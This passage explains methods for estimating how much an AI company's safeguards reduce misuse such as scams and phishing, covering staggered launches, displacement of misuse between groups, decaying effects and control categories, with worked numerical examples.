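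Grouping accounts by actor is only as accurate as the company's links between accounts. Suppose 45 gangs are active and investigators link all their accounts correctly. A year later the same gangs are more careful, and 15 of them each appear as two. The count rises by a third, to 60, although there are no new gangs. If investigators instead became better at finding links, the count would fall even if the number of gangs stayed the same.

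Staggered launches do more, because they create a comparison. Suppose the company divides its countries into two groups at random and introduces a safeguard in group A in March and in group B in June. By May, the observed rate in A has fallen from 2.0 to 1.2 per million conversations, while in B it has fallen from 2.0 to 1.8. The estimated effect is

(1.2 / 2.0) / (1.8 / 2.0) = 0.67

This is a reduction of a third. Anything that changes both groups' rates by the same proportion, such as a new model or a better classifier, cancels out. The random order also removes the feedback seen in the first example, because the company can't launch the safeguard first wherever misuse has just surged.

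The estimate still covers only detected misuse. If scammers in group A have become better at hiding, part of the one-third reduction comes from scams that went undetected. The company would need to measure the detection rate in both groups, preferably by labelling a random sample of conversations from each.

The error is larger when attackers move their misuse from one group to the other. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 misuse events, and a safeguard applied only to A shifts 300 of A's events to B. The comparison gives 700/1,300 = 0.54, an apparent reduction of 46%, although the total has not changed. The company should check whether misuse in B rises when A gets the safeguard. Assigning individual accounts to the groups at random would probably make this shifting worse, because a gang with fifty accounts would have some in each group and could move its work between them.

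Analysts can also overestimate the effect of the later launch if the effect of the first has worn off. Suppose the safeguard initially halves the rate in each group, from 2.0 to 1.0, but A is back at 2.0 by the time the effect appears in B. Using A as the comparison for B would give (1.0/2.0) / (2.0/1.0) = 0.25, a 75% reduction instead of 50%. The comparison group should include only countries that don't yet have the safeguard, so the company must withhold it from some countries for as long as it wants to measure the effect.

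When a company has to launch a safeguard everywhere at once, it can compare the targeted misuse with a control category that the safeguard should not affect. For a phishing safeguard, the control might be flagged attempts to obtain weapons instructions. As in the ratio model for stock market orders, growth in usage and changes in detection cancel out only if they affect both categories equally.

When attackers can switch targets, using the unprotected target as a control can overstate a safeguard's effect. In the American card data, the in-person fraud rate fell to 0.77 of its earlier level, while the rate for remote payments, which chips do not protect, rose to 1.21 times its earlier level. With remote fraud as the control, the ratio is 0.63, so chips would appear to have cut in-person fraud by 37%, compared with 23% without the control. If the remote rate rose because criminals moved there,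 the larger figure counts their move as an extra benefit of chips.

A control category has to be similar enough to phishing to share its trends but different enough that attackers won't switch to it. These requirements conflict, since someone who gives up phishing is more likely to try another kind of fraud than to seek weapons instructions. A company could use several control categories and check whether those closest to phishing rise after the launch. If they do, attackers may have switched to them, and the estimate should rely on the more distant categories.
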